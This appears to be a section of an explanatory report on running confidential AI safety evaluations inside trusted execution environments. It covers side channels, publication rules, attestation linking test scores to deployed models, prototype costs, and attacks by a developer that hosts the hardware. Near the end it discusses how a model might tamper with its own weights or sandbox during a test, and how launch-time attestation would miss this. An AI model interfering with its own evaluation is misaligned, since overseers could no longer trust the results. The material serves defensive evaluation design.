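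A test can leak information about its results even if nobody releases them. Whoever runs the machine can see how long the test takes, and the *Kraken* experiment detected the number of tokens a graphics card was generating from up to a metre away. In a safety test, a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer, so a developer who could see the length of each response could probably estimate how often its model refused. The evaluator can prevent this by making the TEE pad every answer to the same length and spend the same time on each. The 2024 pilot's organisers described timing signals between GPUs as an unsolved problem for larger clusters.

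### Who may publish

A TEE can control who receives a result but not what the recipient does with it, which depends on contracts and the test owner's rules. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing AILuminate results other than the official ones MLCommons publishes. This may be why no AILuminate score for Gemini appeared, although it wouldn't explain why Singapore's results are also missing.

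An evaluator who finds that a model gives useful help with a weapon should tell the developer, and perhaps the government, before the public. Publishing only a pass or fail against an agreed threshold is often enough. But a developer who controls publication can run many tests and announce only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study of the public ranking Chatbot Arena, which found that one leading laboratory privately tested 27 variants of a model and published the top scorer. Keeping the questions secret gives the evaluator some leverage, because the developer can't run the test alone. The two sides could also agree that the TEE will log every run in a public record.

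Readers also can't judge whether the questions in a secret test are any good. Rajore and colleagues recommend having an auditor check the test's quality.

### Matching a score to the deployed model

Even an accurate score may not describe the model people use, because the developer may have updated it since the test or may run it with different instructions and filters.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links a test result to the model later served to users. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. The auditor and developer then load the test and model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs the test, produces one aggregate result, and signs a statement containing that result and the hashes of the model and test. This statement goes into a public log. When the model later serves users, it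 runs in another TEE, which checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

A user, or software acting for the user, can then check that the hash in the answer matches the hash in the published result. The user doesn't have to see the weights or the questions, but does have to trust the TEE's manufacturer.

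Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's TEEs, which ran the model on CPUs. They ran the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General-knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
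| No TEE, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, running the test in the TEE cost $5.80, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 cost of ordinary CPU inference and about 48 times the cost of GPU inference. The paper's summary has the first ratio right but lists the second as 21.7, which is the ratio between ordinary CPU inference and GPU inference.

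Producing 50,000 tokens would take seven and a half hours in the TEE and about four minutes on the GPU. Little of this gap comes from the TEE's protection, which slowed the model by only 10%. The main cause is that CPUs are slow at this work. The TEE version also cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost as little as five times the normal price. Later measurements on the H100 and B200 found a slowdown of far less than fivefold, so the prototype's high costs are now a weak argument against the method.

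The smaller weights are a more lasting concern. To fit a large model into a TEE, the design lets the developer compress it and proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model, which also had a shorter context, scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge. A test of a weakened copy could miss a dangerous ability in the model that the public uses.

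Microsoft sells a confidential inference service that offers part of the same assurance. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). Including the system prompt is sensible because changing it can change how often a model refuses requests. The procedure used for Gemini, by contrast, ends when the TEE shuts down, and nothing links a score to the service that the public uses.

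Trask and colleagues hope attestation will also catch a model that interferes with its own test. They speculate that if a model altered its weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But a measurement taken at launch wouldn't change, so detecting the alteration would require software in the TEE that keeps checking the files while the model runs.

### When the developer owns the building

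Google trained the model, wrote the inference code, ran the cloud service and verified the attestation report. Nothing suggests that it abused this position, but an evaluator has to consider what a dishonest developer could do in the same position.

The easiest attacks need only software. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding 28 flaws, eight of them serious, in a TEE service run by Meta. The system loaded a configuration file after taking the measurement that users check, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded hostile code while the attestation still looked correct. The review let WhatsApp fix such flaws, which is an argument for having outsiders inspect everything that runs. In the Gemini test, some of the code that handled the questions was not inspected.

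The developer can also attack the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to break a TEE's guarantees, and that it couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Interposer attacks have undermined both claims, including on Intel TDX, the technology used for Gemini. A developer running its own cloud has the physical access and software control that these attacks need, so it could copy the questions or send the evaluator a forged report. It also knows when the evaluator is coming and can prepare the machine.

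An operator could also put a probe on the links between the H200s in the GLM-5.1 test, which are unencrypted because the H200 is a Hopper chip, and read values computed from the questions.

Moving the test elsewhere shifts the risk to someone else.

| Who hosts the machine | What the host could take with an interposer | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Questions and answers | Evaluator |
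| Evaluator | Weights | Developer |
| Independent cloud company | Both | Both |

Hosting by the developer usually makes the most sense, because the evaluator can replace leaked questions but the developer can't recall stolen weights. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, so it would still be useful if some leaked. Developer hosting is harder to justify when the questions are themselves dangerous, such as a government's questions about weapons design. An independent host makes sense only if both sides trust it more than they trust each other.

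An evaluator whose questions run on the developer's machine can use each question in only one evaluation and check later whether the questions leaked. To check, the evaluator gives the developer's next model a mixture of used and fresh questions of equal difficulty. If the model gets 90% of 500 used questions right and 70% of 500 fresh ones, the difference is about eight times the standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance. If it gets 75% and 70%, the difference is less than two standard errors, so a developer that trained lightly on the stolen questions could escape notice. The check also detects a leak only after the first score has been used.

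The remaining defence is to have people watch the machine. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats physical security as a prerequisite when the parties distrust each other. It relies on access controls, guards and inspection to ensure that devices are wired and installed correctly, and does not need chips that both sides trust. If this were applied to a test, the evaluator's staff would choose the server at random, inspect its memory sockets, seal the case and stay beside it until the run ends. This would again put outsiders in the developer's server room, although they would have no reason to touch the weights. With a tamper-responding enclosure around the server, the staff could inspect it once and leave.
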